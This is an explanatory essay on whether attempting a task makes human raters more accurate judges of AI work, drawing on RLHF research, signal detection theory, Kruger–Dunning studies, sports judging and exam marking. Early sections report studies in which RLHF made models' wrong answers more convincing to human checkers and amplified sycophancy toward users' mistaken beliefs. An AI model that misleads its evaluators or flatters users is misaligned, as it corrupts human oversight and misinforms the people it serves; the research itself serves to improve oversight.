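# Does having attempted a task make human raters better judges of AI work?

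## What is being asked, and how a rater's accuracy is measured

A rater is a person who scores, compares or checks the output of an AI system. Developers use raters' verdicts to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and to measure how well they perform. Raters often judge work they have never tried to do, such as a proof, a computer program or a summary of a long document. Examiners and editors usually have years of experience doing the work they judge, and it seems plausible that some experience of the task would also make raters of AI work more accurate. If a little practice were enough, it would be a cheap way to improve a lot of data. But practice might also leave raters no more accurate, or only make them harsher.

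### How ratings reach the model

The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. First, people rank several outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, perhaps by majority vote. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly raters would score any output, including outputs nobody has rated. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores.

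In the widely used Bradley–Terry version of the reward model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The formula can also be inverted to turn a rate of preference p into a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information about the answers would give lists a bonus of about 0.64. People may have good reasons to like lists, but the bonus would apply to every list, good or bad. In separate tests that exaggerated one surface feature at a time, such features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences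 and −0.12 with people's, so the trained model tended to favor them and people did not.

Random errors do less damage than errors in a common direction, because they largely cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the reward model learns the shared errors as if they were part of what people want. Even a bias that shifts an even choice to 53 to 47 changes the fitted reward gap by 0.12.

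The last step can then enlarge the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(β × reward) and then rescales, where β is the strength of the training. Any trait that is over-represented among the high-reward answers becomes more common. Their example is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They took prompts that contained a mistake, generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that some of this bias may come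 from raters who share the user's misconception, which is where a rater's own grasp of the task would matter.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. The training barely improved the models' correctness but made their mistakes more persuasive. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although the training signal there was whether the program passed two simple tests, as a substitute for human ratings. The models were small ones of that period, and the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

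### Three senses of "having attempted"

In the study by Wen and colleagues, engineering and computer science students with Python experience checked the AI's programs. Whether they had "attempted the task" depends on which of three things the phrase means. They had **task skill**, the lasting ability to do the work well, which usually comes from long experience. The procedure gave them warm-up examples for the rating itself, but no **practice**, meaning a short spell of solving similar problems just before rating. It also didn't include an **item attempt**, which means trying the problem to be judged before seeing the AI's solution, because the students saw the model's program from the start.

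Evidence about the effect of task skill, practice or item attempts is weak evidence about the effect of the others. People with task skill differ from people without it in schooling, interest and probably general ability, and they built the skill over years. So even if programmers judge code better than non-programmers, thirty minutes of coding might not improve a non-programmer's judgment at all. Practice might remind raters where the difficulties lie, but it doesn't give them an answer to the next item. An item attempt gives them an answer to compare with the AI's, which could help them judge that item without making them better judges of anything else. If so, a reference answer, which is a trusted solution supplied by the developer, might help just as much. A developer also pays for practice only once per rater, but pays for item attempts on every item.

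A failed attempt may affect a rater quite differently from a successful one. The nearest evidence is in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets of people making two-way decisions with an AI adviser, on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. When people's own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 80% of the time. So people mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. These figures call for some caution, because for part of the data Berger and colleagues had to infer the unaided answer from people who worked without advice. Failure is also more common on hard items, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of failing. Still, attempting an item that most raters get wrong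 could make them worse judges even if attempting an easier one helps, and an average over both would hide this.

### Accuracy is not agreement

Measuring a rater's accuracy requires ground truth, an independent standard for which ratings are right. For programs this may be a thorough set of tests, and for reading questions the consensus of careful readers with no time limit. Checking raters against one another is less expensive, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) warn in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that raters can be consistent and still inaccurate. In the programming study of Wen and colleagues, one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with another's but only 0.49 with the programs' correctness. The raters shared habits, chiefly relying on a few simple tests, that led them to agree on wrong ratings as well as right ones.

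Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish examined ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected for research on RLHF. Raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy in 68.5% of double-rated cases, but weighted kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was only 0.50. For coherence, it was 0.31. Most raters gave the top mark so often that much of the raw agreement could be due to chance. Such heavily skewed scores also lower kappa, so the low values do not prove that the raters were careless.

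When quality is a matter of taste, the ground truth depends on the purpose of the rating. Coyne distinguishes several roles that raters can have. If they stand in for the system's designers, the designers' own labels are the standard. If they report on a fact, that fact is the standard, and expertise matters. If they are evidence of what a community thinks, the sample should be representative, and disagreement among raters is information rather than error. If they have the authority to decide, there is no outside standard by which they could be wrong.

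In the last two cases, one can at least ask whether a rating reflects a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF may not capture genuine preferences, and they propose checking whether people give the same rating later or under a different wording. When they dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But consistency is a weak test, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass it while rating something other than what the developer intended.

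The claim that attempting a task makes raters more accurate can be tested mainly where answers can be checked. Someone who has tried to write a sonnet, for example, may come to value different things in sonnets, and whether that makes them a better rater depends on whose taste the ratings are supposed to capture.

### Discrimination and strictness

Even when the correct verdicts are known, the percentage a rater gets right depends on both **discrimination**, which is how well the rater tells good work from bad, and **strictness**, which is how readily the rater rejects work of either kind. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions on uncertain evidence, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people overseeing AI, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson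 and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score how well job candidates check an AI's work.

The idea is that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of how sound it is. Good answers leave better impressions on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The rater accepts whatever falls above some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the curves, and strictness is the position of the threshold. Both can be calculated from two rates: the hit rate, here the share of good answers that the rater accepts, and the false-acceptance rate, the share of bad answers that the rater accepts. The standard formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out, are:

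d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell good work from bad. A higher c means a stricter rater.

Take an invented rater who judges one batch of answers without any attempt at the task and a comparable batch after an attempt.

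| | Before the attempt | After the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Bad answers accepted | 60% | 35% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Strictness (c) | −0.77 | −0.14 |
| Correct verdicts if 80% of answers are good | 80% | 73% |
| Correct verdicts if 40% of answers are good | 60% | 69% |

The rater now rejects 65% of the bad answers instead of 40%, but d′ has hardly changed, so they have become stricter and only slightly better at telling good answers from bad. A study that counted only the bad answers caught would mistake this for a large improvement. Whether the added strictness raises accuracy depends on how many of the answers are good. If 80% are good, the additional good answers wrongly rejected outnumber the additional bad ones caught, and accuracy falls by seven points. If only 40% are good, accuracy rises by nine points. The two effects balance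 when 62.5% are good. Accuracy alone can also make a rater look better than they are, since someone who accepted every answer unread would score 80% when 80% of the answers are good.

Strictness can still be useful. On the better batch, about 86% of the answers that the rater accepts before the attempt are good, compared with 90% afterwards, and a hospital or a bank might willingly reject some good work for that improvement. But raters can become stricter if asked to, without any practice. Strictness also matters much less when the rater must choose the better of two answers, as in much of RLHF, because the rater can't reject both. The invented rater would pick the good answer from a good–bad pair about 77% of the time both before and after the attempt, assuming no habit of favouring one side of the screen.

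A real case close to the invented one is *Bad News*, an online game in which players practise spreading misinformation in order to learn to recognise it. Early evaluations found that players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a later reanalysis that separated the two measures. In all but two cases, it found that players had become more sceptical of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. One exception was a study in India that gave every participant the same set of headlines before the game and another set after it. Seabrooke and colleagues varied which set came first, tested 150 people of Indian nationality, and found no significant change in either measure. A few other recent studies found that players got better at telling true from false, but the gains were mostly very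 small.

Training can raise discrimination, however. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that d′ rose by 0.36 after analysts studied example images in a training session, with no significant change in strictness. The analysts did not make any images, so the result is not evidence that attempting a task helps, but it does show that d′ can detect a real improvement.

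The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, changing the threshold alone can shift d′. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* describes this problem as the source of substantial errors in memory research. A difference as small as 0.03 could easily arise this way. Researchers who collect graded ratings can avoid the problem by plotting hits against false acceptances at every threshold and comparing the whole curves, as Seabrooke and colleagues did.

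The first question is therefore whether experience of attempting the task (long-held skill, brief practice or a try at the item itself) improves a rater's discrimination, not just their strictness. The second is whether any such gain is worth the rater's time.

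## How an attempt could sharpen or distort a rater's judgment

An attempt can help a rater tell good answers from bad ones only if it gives the rater information that distinguishes them. A puzzle shows where that information might come from. Four cards on a table show A, 7, B and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to name the cards that someone must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Suppose an AI answers "A and 7", explaining that the A needs an odd number on its back and the 7 needs a vowel. This explanation is easy to read but wrong. Nothing behind the 7 could break the rule, because the rule allows a consonant behind an odd number. A vowel behind the 4 would break it, so the right answer is A and 4.

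### What an attempt could add

A rater who worked out "A and 4" before reading the AI's explanation will notice the conflict at once, and the explanation cannot have shaped the rater's answer. This independence is especially useful when models have become better at writing convincing explanations for wrong answers, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Even an unfinished attempt could help by showing the rater where errors occur. A rater who hesitated over the 7 knows it is the hard part and will probably read the AI's sentence about it more carefully. This knowledge carries over to similar problems, so it is the main reason to expect practice to help.

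A finished solution that is easy to follow can make the task itself seem easy, and an attempt could also correct that impression. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments on this illusion with 2,225 people. In one, people watched a man pull a tablecloth out from under some dishes, either once or 20 times, and then rated their own chance of doing it at the first try. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.12 after one viewing and 3.91 after 20. In later experiments with darts, the moonwalk and an online game, repeated watching raised people's expectations but not their performance. A little experience of the task reduced the illusion. People who watched someone juggle and then held the pins were less inclined to think they had improved.

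These skills were mostly physical, but raters of AI work usually read text. In the tablecloth experiment, people who had a minute to read written instructions were not significantly more confident than people who had five seconds. The illusion may therefore be weaker for written solutions.

Wald and O'Brien (2020), in *Clueless Critics*, examined how the same illusion affects judgments of other people. Participants watched a video of someone drawing a hand well, saw another person's poor attempt, and decided how large a bonus it deserved, up to ten cents. Then they tried the drawing themselves and set the bonus again. Repeated watching had made them harsher, and trying the drawing made them less harsh. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Wald and O'Brien suggest that people could complete a practice trial before evaluating others.

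That advice may be fair to human performers, but it doesn't follow that practice would improve ratings of AI work. The participants judged only a bad drawing, so the experiment shows a change in strictness but doesn't measure how well they could tell good drawings from bad ones. A wrong program is also wrong however hard it was to write, so a rater who has just found the task difficult might be too lenient.

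### Whether doing and judging take the same skills

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes the best-known argument that, in many fields, the skills people need to do a task well are the same ones they need to recognise good work, their own or anyone else's. For example, a person needs to know the rules of grammar both to write a correct sentence and to see that a sentence is incorrect. Two of the paper's experiments bear more directly on raters than its famous finding that poor performers overestimate themselves.

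In one study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part of it underlined, and students chose whether to keep that part or replace it with one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, the 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter each graded five classmates' tests. The bottom group's grades had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top group. The bottom group's grades were off by a total of 17.4 points across the five tests, and the top group's by 9.2.

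The correlations are more useful here because they don't change when a grader takes the same number of points off every test. They suggest that the two groups differed in how well they could tell stronger tests from weaker ones, although the groups were small and the difference was only just statistically significant. Every grader had attempted the same test, but this had not made up for the less skilled group's lack of skill at the task. Seeing classmates' answers did not help the weaker students much either. They rated their own performance no lower after grading, while the top group raised their estimates of where they ranked, which had been too low.

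Grading a multiple-choice test without an answer key is also nearly the same activity as taking it, so skill at one could hardly differ from skill at the other. Skill at doing and skill at judging can differ much more where checking is easier than solving. Someone who could never complete a hard sudoku can still confirm that a completed one obeys the rules. Kruger and Dunning limit their claim to fields in which competence requires mostly knowledge. Basketball coaches understand a game they may play badly, and art appraisers can judge calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it.

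The other experiment tested whether improving people's skill would improve their judgment. 140 students attempted ten card problems like the one above. Half of them, picked at random, then spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught techniques for testing such rules, while the rest did something unrelated. Everyone then went back through their own test and marked each answer right or wrong. On average, the students who got the packet accurately marked 9.3 of their ten answers, and the others 6.3. Among students whose test scores were in the bottom quarter, the averages were 9.3 and 3.5. The weakest students apparently needed the teaching, as well as the attempt, to recognise most of their mistakes.

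The second pair of figures is hard to interpret for students in the bottom quarter. They had solved an average of only 0.3 problems out of ten, so a student who called every answer wrong would have marked about 9.7 correctly without understanding any of them. The experiment cannot show whether these students became better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only stricter. The packet did not make everyone stricter, though, because the top quarter, who had solved every problem, raised their estimates of their own scores after the teaching. The experiment is good evidence that a short lesson can improve people's judgment of their own work on one narrow type of puzzle. It does not show whether the same amount of practice without a lesson would do so, or whether the gain would extend to judging other people's work.

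Most of the criticism of Kruger and Dunning concerns overestimation. Across their experiments, students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argue that these students lack the skill to see their own errors. The critics reply that the pattern would appear even if skilled and unskilled people were equally bad at rating themselves. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate by more than 50 points on average, while the top quarter would underestimate by only a little over 20. Regression to the mean adds to the effect, because students who are unlucky on the day are more likely to land in the bottom quarter, with scores that understate their ability.

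The limits of the grading scale can also skew students' predictions, since a student near zero has little room to guess too low. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) models students as predicting their exam grades with random error, within the limits of the scale. The model includes no psychological difference between strong and weak students, yet it reproduced the Dunning–Kruger pattern almost perfectly when fitted to the predictions of 665 students in Moscow.

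Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that regression alone would not explain why the bottom group was so much more wrong than the top group, or why teaching corrected the bottom group's estimates. A general tendency to rate oneself above average explains the first but not the second.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the psychological explanation more directly. They gave 151 current and former university students 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more with a confidence rating after each. Using separate puzzles to measure skill removed most of the effect of luck. Weaker participants still overestimated their results, but this was overwhelmingly because their scores were low, not because they were especially blind to their errors. They were less confident than stronger participants and worse at telling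 their right answers from their wrong ones, an ability that had a correlation of 0.66 with performance. The reason seems to be that they had less information to go on, since they used what they had about as efficiently as anyone else.

The objection therefore refutes a theory of overconfidence, but it does little to weaken the claim that people who do a task badly are worse at recognising when it has gone well, which is what matters for raters. It also doesn't apply to the grading experiment, in which students judged other people's tests. If luck had put some students in the wrong group, it would have reduced the difference between the two groups. So the more a rater learns about the problem from an attempt, the more the attempt should help, and a rater who makes no progress may gain very little.

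### How an attempt could mislead

A rater who has written down "A and 7" may be a worse judge than one who has written nothing. The most obvious danger is anchoring, or staying too close to one's own first answer. If the AI answers "A and 4", the rater has a reason to look for faults in that answer. The rater may also find a wrong explanation from the AI convincing if it supports the rater's own choice. People in the datasets of Berger and colleagues tended to keep their own wrong answers, which suggests that this danger is real.

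An attempt can also narrow a rater's idea of what a good solution looks like. The card problem has only one right answer, but a theorem may have several proofs, and a program can be written in many ways. A rater who spent twenty minutes on one approach, even a correct one, might treat a missing step as an error when the AI's method doesn't need that step.

A failed attempt creates a different problem if the rater takes it as the standard. Someone who got halfway through a proof may be too impressed by an AI that reaches the end, whether or not the proof is valid. Another rater might conclude that the problem cannot be solved and dismiss a correct solution. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, a review of research on what people take from failure, offers some support for the first worry, because it describes how people lower their goals after failing and raise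 them after success. It also concludes that people tend to learn less from failure than from success, though often more than from passively looking at questions and answers. A failed attempt might still be useful if it makes the rater less confident in their own answer without lowering their standard for the AI's.

Solving a task could also distort a rater's judgment through the **curse of knowledge**, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when thinking about someone who doesn't know it. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) found that adults who knew how an event had turned out were worse at reasoning about what another person would believe about it. Similarly, a rater who has just solved a problem might fill in a missing step in the AI's argument without noticing, and so pass an incomplete proof, or might think an explanation is clear when a beginner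 would be lost. The experiment was about other people's beliefs, so applying it to ratings is an inference, but a plausible one when the rater has to judge how helpful an answer would be to somebody else.

Long experience may also distort a rater's judgment. *Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers* (Billeter and Larson, 2017) found that expertise made people more accurate judges of high-level competitions but less accurate judges of low-level ones. Experts also gave more critical ratings overall. The paper's explanation is that experts become used to near-ideal performance and find it harder to perceive differences far below that level. A little practice would hardly shift a rater's standards that far, so the finding is more a reason for caution about hiring experts to rate weak models than about giving ordinary raters some practice.

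### What a match or a mismatch is worth

Simple arithmetic shows when comparing answers helps. Suppose each question has one right answer and k equally likely wrong ones. The AI is right with probability q, and the rater's answer is right with probability p. For now, assume their errors are independent, so whether the AI is right doesn't affect the probability that the rater is. The rater looks only at the two final answers, accepts the AI's answer if they match and rejects it otherwise.

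The rater gives the correct verdict in two situations. One is that both answers are right, which happens with probability qp. The other is that the AI is wrong and the rater's answer differs from it. The rater matches a wrong AI answer only by being wrong in the same way, which has probability (1 − p)/k. The rater's accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)/k)

The comparison to beat is a rater who accepts everything, whose accuracy is simply q. Solving for p gives the point at which matching becomes the better rule:

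p > 1 − (1 − q) / (q + (1 − q)/k)

On a four-option question, where k is 3, a rater needs to be right about 45% of the time for the rule to help if the AI is right 60% of the time. The rater needs about 77% if the AI is right 80% of the time, and about 95% if it is right 95% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, judgments made with the rule are exactly as accurate as the rater's own answers, so the rule helps only if the rater is more accurate than the AI. As models improve, fewer raters will be accurate enough to use their own answers in this way.

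In the grammar experiment, the average student answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, and each question had four wrong options. A grader who checked answers against their own would therefore need to be right on about 55% of the questions to judge individual answers as accurately as someone who marked every answer correct. The top group had been right on 82% of the questions and the bottom group on 46%, so by this arithmetic the bottom group would judge less accurately than someone who marked every answer correct. The students' errors were surely not independent, so the figures are only a rough guide.

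Even a weak rater's attempt contains some information. The table below shows how much, assuming the AI is right 80% of the time and there are three wrong options.

| Rater's own accuracy | Chance the AI is right after a match | Chance the AI is right after a mismatch | Accuracy if the rater accepts only matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 57% |
| 75% | 97% | 52% | 78% |
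| 90% | 99% | 29% | 91% |

A rater with 25% accuracy is guessing, so comparing answers doesn't change the chance that the AI is right. If the rater's accuracy is 50%, a match raises that chance from 80% to 92%, and a mismatch lowers it to 71%. The AI is still probably right after a mismatch, because the rater is wrong more often than the AI is. A rater who treats every mismatch as proof that the AI is wrong will judge correctly 57% of the time, compared with 80% for accepting every answer. A mismatch makes the AI more likely to be wrong than right only when the rater's accuracy is above the 77% threshold.

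In signal detection terms, the rater who is right half the time has a d′ of about 0.97 but is too strict for a batch in which most answers are good. The rater could make better use of the same information by treating a mismatch as a reason to look again. In this example, rechecking only the mismatches would save time, since they make up 57% of the answers, and would still cover 83% of the AI's errors.

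After a mismatch, the odds are 2.4 to 1 that the AI is right. Even this weak rater should therefore reject every mismatch if accepting a bad answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

Comparisons between two answers avoid much of the problem. Suppose the rater sees one right answer and one wrong answer to the same question, picks whichever matches their own, and flips a coin if neither does. If each question has three wrong options and the rater's own answers are right 50% of the time, they will pick the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who knew nothing. But a careful rater would also read the reasoning, and might do better than 67% without attempting the question first.

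### Shared errors and open-ended work

Assuming independent errors makes a match look like stronger evidence than it is. People and models find some of the same questions hard, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Far more people choose "A and 7" than "B and 7", for example. Suppose that the rater is right half the time and the AI 80% of the time, as before, but that they always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A match is then no evidence that the AI is right, because the chance of that is 80% whether or not the answers agree.

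An attempt can mislead raters more if they and the AI also fail on the same questions. Suppose a rater is right on 60% of the questions the AI gets right and only 10% of those it gets wrong, which still comes to 50% overall. If they share every wrong answer, the AI is right in 73% of the matches and 94% of the mismatches, so it is more likely to be wrong when the rater agrees with it. This case is extreme, but a milder version would arise if raters shared a user's misconception, as Shapira and colleagues suggest they sometimes do. An attempt would then make those raters more confident in the errors that a developer most needs them to catch. Practice that teaches raters about the tempting mistake could help, while more unaided attempts at the same kind of question might only reinforce it.

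A rater's own answer is a less reliable check on open-ended work, because two different answers can both be good. Suppose a rater and an AI each produce a good answer 80% of the time, choosing independently among four equally good solutions. If there are also three possible wrong answers, a rater who accepts only matches will judge the AI's answer correctly 35% of the time. With only one good solution, that figure would be 83%. With four, however, a mismatch lowers the chance that the AI's answer is good only from 80% to 77%, so it should hardly affect the rating.

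When a rater's solution differs from the AI's, the rater can sometimes still use it to check the AI's work by comparing specific results or facts instead of whole solutions. The rater can run two different programs on the same inputs and see whether the outputs agree, or check that two proofs get the same number from a calculation they approach differently. Attempting a summary might leave the rater with a list of facts that any good summary of the document should include. A poem has no such results or facts to compare. The rater's poem is one of many that someone might have written, so its differences from the AI's poem are not evidence of error.

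## Comparisons of judges who can do the task with judges who cannot

If doing a task and judging it draw on the same skills, people who can do the task should judge it more accurately than people who can't. Sport provides the most direct tests, because researchers can easily check whether a judge can do, for example, a handspring. Studies of school exam marking are larger, but researchers have usually recorded what markers had studied and taught without checking whether they could answer the questions. All of these comparisons measure the effect of task skill, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of practice or of attempting the specific item being judged.

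### Gymnastics judges

Many people in sport assume that a good judge must have been an athlete. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) reports that people in Germany must have won medals in dressage before they can judge it, and that judo in France has similar rules. Pizzera had tested the assumption in an earlier experiment, in which 58 gymnastics judges scored videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Only some of the judges could perform the skill themselves. Pizzera measured the judges' accuracy by how close their scores came to a reference score for each performance, based on detailed video analysis and on the ratings of expert judges who had replays and slow motion.

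The judges who could perform the skill were significantly more accurate than those who couldn't. Whether a judge could perform it explained 26% of the variance in judging scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.51. If the two groups were equal in size, their average scores differed by about 1.2 standard deviations, and a randomly chosen judge who could perform the skill would be more accurate than one who couldn't about four times in five.

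Judges' ability to do the particular beam skill on the screen predicted how well they judged it, and adding their general experience as gymnasts, spectators or judges did not improve the prediction. This counts against the objection that people who can do a skill judge it better only because they have spent more time around gymnastics. If the same were true of AI work, a developer who needed raters for geometry proofs would have to find people who can prove things in geometry, not just people with a general mathematical background.

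In a later study, 35 judges scored videos of 21 gymnasts on the vault. The judges who could do the vault were not significantly more accurate than the others, and *Exploring the influence of judging experience on individual differences in figure skating* notes the contrast with the beam. Judges with a higher licence did score more accurately than judges with a lower one. The researchers also tracked where the judges looked. Those who could do the vault had similar gaze patterns to the judges with a higher licence, except that they paid more attention to the gymnasts' feet. They seem to have known where to look, but this did not make their scores significantly more accurate.

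If its 35 judges were evenly split, the vault experiment had about a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on the beam, but only about a 40% chance of detecting one half that size. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, so the true effect on the beam may be smaller than the measured one. Being able to do a skill might therefore help judges moderately on both pieces of apparatus, or it might help on the beam alone.

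Everyone in those two experiments was a trained judge. *Judging performance in gymnastics* (Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, 2012) compared 23 judges with 23 sports students who had never judged. The judges had about eight years' experience, but none had ever been able to do a handspring on the vault. The students could all do one, but they didn't know the judging guidelines. Both groups watched three example vaults, heard what score each would typically get, and then scored 20 more from 0 to 8.

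The two groups ranked the vaults in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. The students' experience of doing the vault apparently served them about as well as the judges' training. But the correlation is between whole groups' rankings, and combining 23 people's scores removes much of their individual error, so one student and one judge would probably have agreed less. The experiment also had no group without either kind of experience, and complete beginners might have produced a similar ranking after seeing the three examples.

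The students scored the vaults about one point lower than the judges on average. The experiment can't show which group was right, because Heinen and colleagues had no independent score for each vault. They did measure the gymnasts' movements. Nine separate measurements, such as the speed at take-off and the angle at which the gymnast met the vaulting table, explained 68% of the variance in the judges' scores. They explained 41% of the variance in the students' scores, which was not statistically significant. The students' scores were more closely related to how much the whole movement resembled a model vault. The judges may have been checking the points listed in their guidelines while the students went by the overall form. These percentages are imprecise, though, because there were nine measurements and only 20 vaults.

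*The Relationship Between the Perceived Movement Quality and the Kinematic Pattern* (Mack, Schmidt and Heinen, 2021) compared ten gymnasts, ten judges or coaches, and ten novices. Participants watched pairs of videos of a beam skill and said which performance was better, much as raters do in RLHF. The researchers then measured how closely the groups agreed on which performances were similar in quality, with 1 meaning perfect correspondence. The judges and coaches matched the gymnasts at 0.62 and the novices at 0.68. The gymnasts and novices matched each other at only 0.32, which was not statistically significant. So people who could do the skill were no closer to the trained judges than novices were. The study had no ground truth for quality, so it can't show which group was most accurate.

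The figure-skating paper instead tests whether judging experience helps people who can already do the jump. Three novice judges and three skaters, all of whom had passed a test that requires a double Axel, scored 30 double Axels from the 2019 world championships on a scale from −5 to +5. The paper compared their scores with the average of the nine official judges' scores, excluding the highest and lowest. The skaters were off by an average of 0.91 points and the novice judges by 1.06. This difference was not significant, but with three people in each group, only a very large one would have been. The novice judges agreed with one another more than the skaters did on five of the six criteria for a good jump, so a little judging experience may have made their judgments more uniform without making them more accurate.

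### Playing and watching

People who can play a sport have usually watched a lot of it too. In *Foul or dive?*, Renden, Kerstens and colleagues (2012) separated the effects of playing and watching by recruiting 12 football fans who used wheelchairs and had little experience of playing. These fans, along with skilled referees, skilled players and novices, watched clips of tackles and decided whether each fall was a foul or a dive. An expert panel had established the right answers from replays at several angles.

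Referees were right 72.2% of the time and players 72.0%, compared with 61.1% for fans and 57.4% for novices. If nobody favoured either answer, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.2 for referees and players, 0.6 for fans and 0.4 for novices. The fans were not reliably better than the novices, so watching football seems to have taught them little about this decision, although a group of 12 is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The 11-point gap between players and fans may partly reflect the experience of being tackled, but players also get coaching and have more reason to care whether referees make these decisions correctly.

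Baseball players had a similar advantage. In *Motor expertise influences strike and ball judgements in baseball*, Cañal-Bruland, Kreinbucher and Oudejans (2012) showed film of pitches to experienced players, umpires and novices, and asked them to judge whether each pitch was a strike. The players were significantly more accurate than the novices and tended to be more accurate than the umpires. All three groups leaned towards calling strikes, so this bias could not account for the differences between them. The players seem instead to have been better at telling strikes from balls.

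Two other experiments that Pizzera reviews fit the pattern. Pole vaulters were about as accurate as pole-vaulting judges at deciding whether an athlete had broken the rules by steadying the bar, and spectators were less accurate than either. Some of those judges had been vaulters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of vaulting and judging experience very well. Basketball players were more accurate than people who had only watched the game, such as coaches and sports journalists, at predicting whether a free throw would go in, and they made their predictions earlier. Predicting a shot is a different task from judging its quality, but both depend on noticing the same small movements.

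Having played seems to matter more in some sports than in others. Pizzera and Raab (2012), in *Perceptual judgments of sports officials are influenced by their motor and visual experience*, surveyed 370 officials from four sports. Pizzera reports that years of officiating best predicted performance in handball, ice hockey and trampoline, and that years as an athlete also predicted it in ice hockey and trampoline. In football, years as a spectator best predicted performance. The football result is hard to reconcile with the poor results of the wheelchair-using fans, unless watching mainly helps people who have also played or refereed. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments because it measured performance by written exams and observers' evaluation forms, and relied on the officials' own accounts of their past.

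The usual explanation for athletes' good judgment gives some reason not to expect the same of people who rate text. According to the common coding approach, a theory in psychology, the mind represents doing a movement and seeing it in the same form, so experience of one improves the other. In a brain-imaging study that Pizzera describes, ballet dancers watched ballet moves they had performed and moves from capoeira, a Brazilian martial art, they had not. Regions thought to link seeing with doing were more active when they watched the ballet. A rater who reads a proof or a program has no movement to recognise. If skill at mathematics helps someone check a proof, it probably does so through knowledge of the rules and of common mistakes, and the results from sport are weak evidence of how large that benefit would be.

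### Examination markers

Marking an exam is much more like rating AI work. A marker reads somebody else's answers, often hundreds of them, and scores them by written instructions. British exam boards have traditionally wanted markers with a relevant degree and at least three terms of teaching experience. According to Meadows (2006), *Can we predict who will be a reliable marker?*, the boards had reason to find out whether these requirements were necessary, because markers were in short supply and computers had made it possible to send different questions to different people.

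Most of this research uses a chief or principal examiner's mark as the ground truth. Exam boards also treat that mark as correct when they monitor their markers, an assumption that *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* sets out to test. The assumption is fairly harmless for questions with one right answer, but markers who disagree with the principal examiner about an essay may just have a different view of it, so the studies measure how well people apply one examiner's standard.

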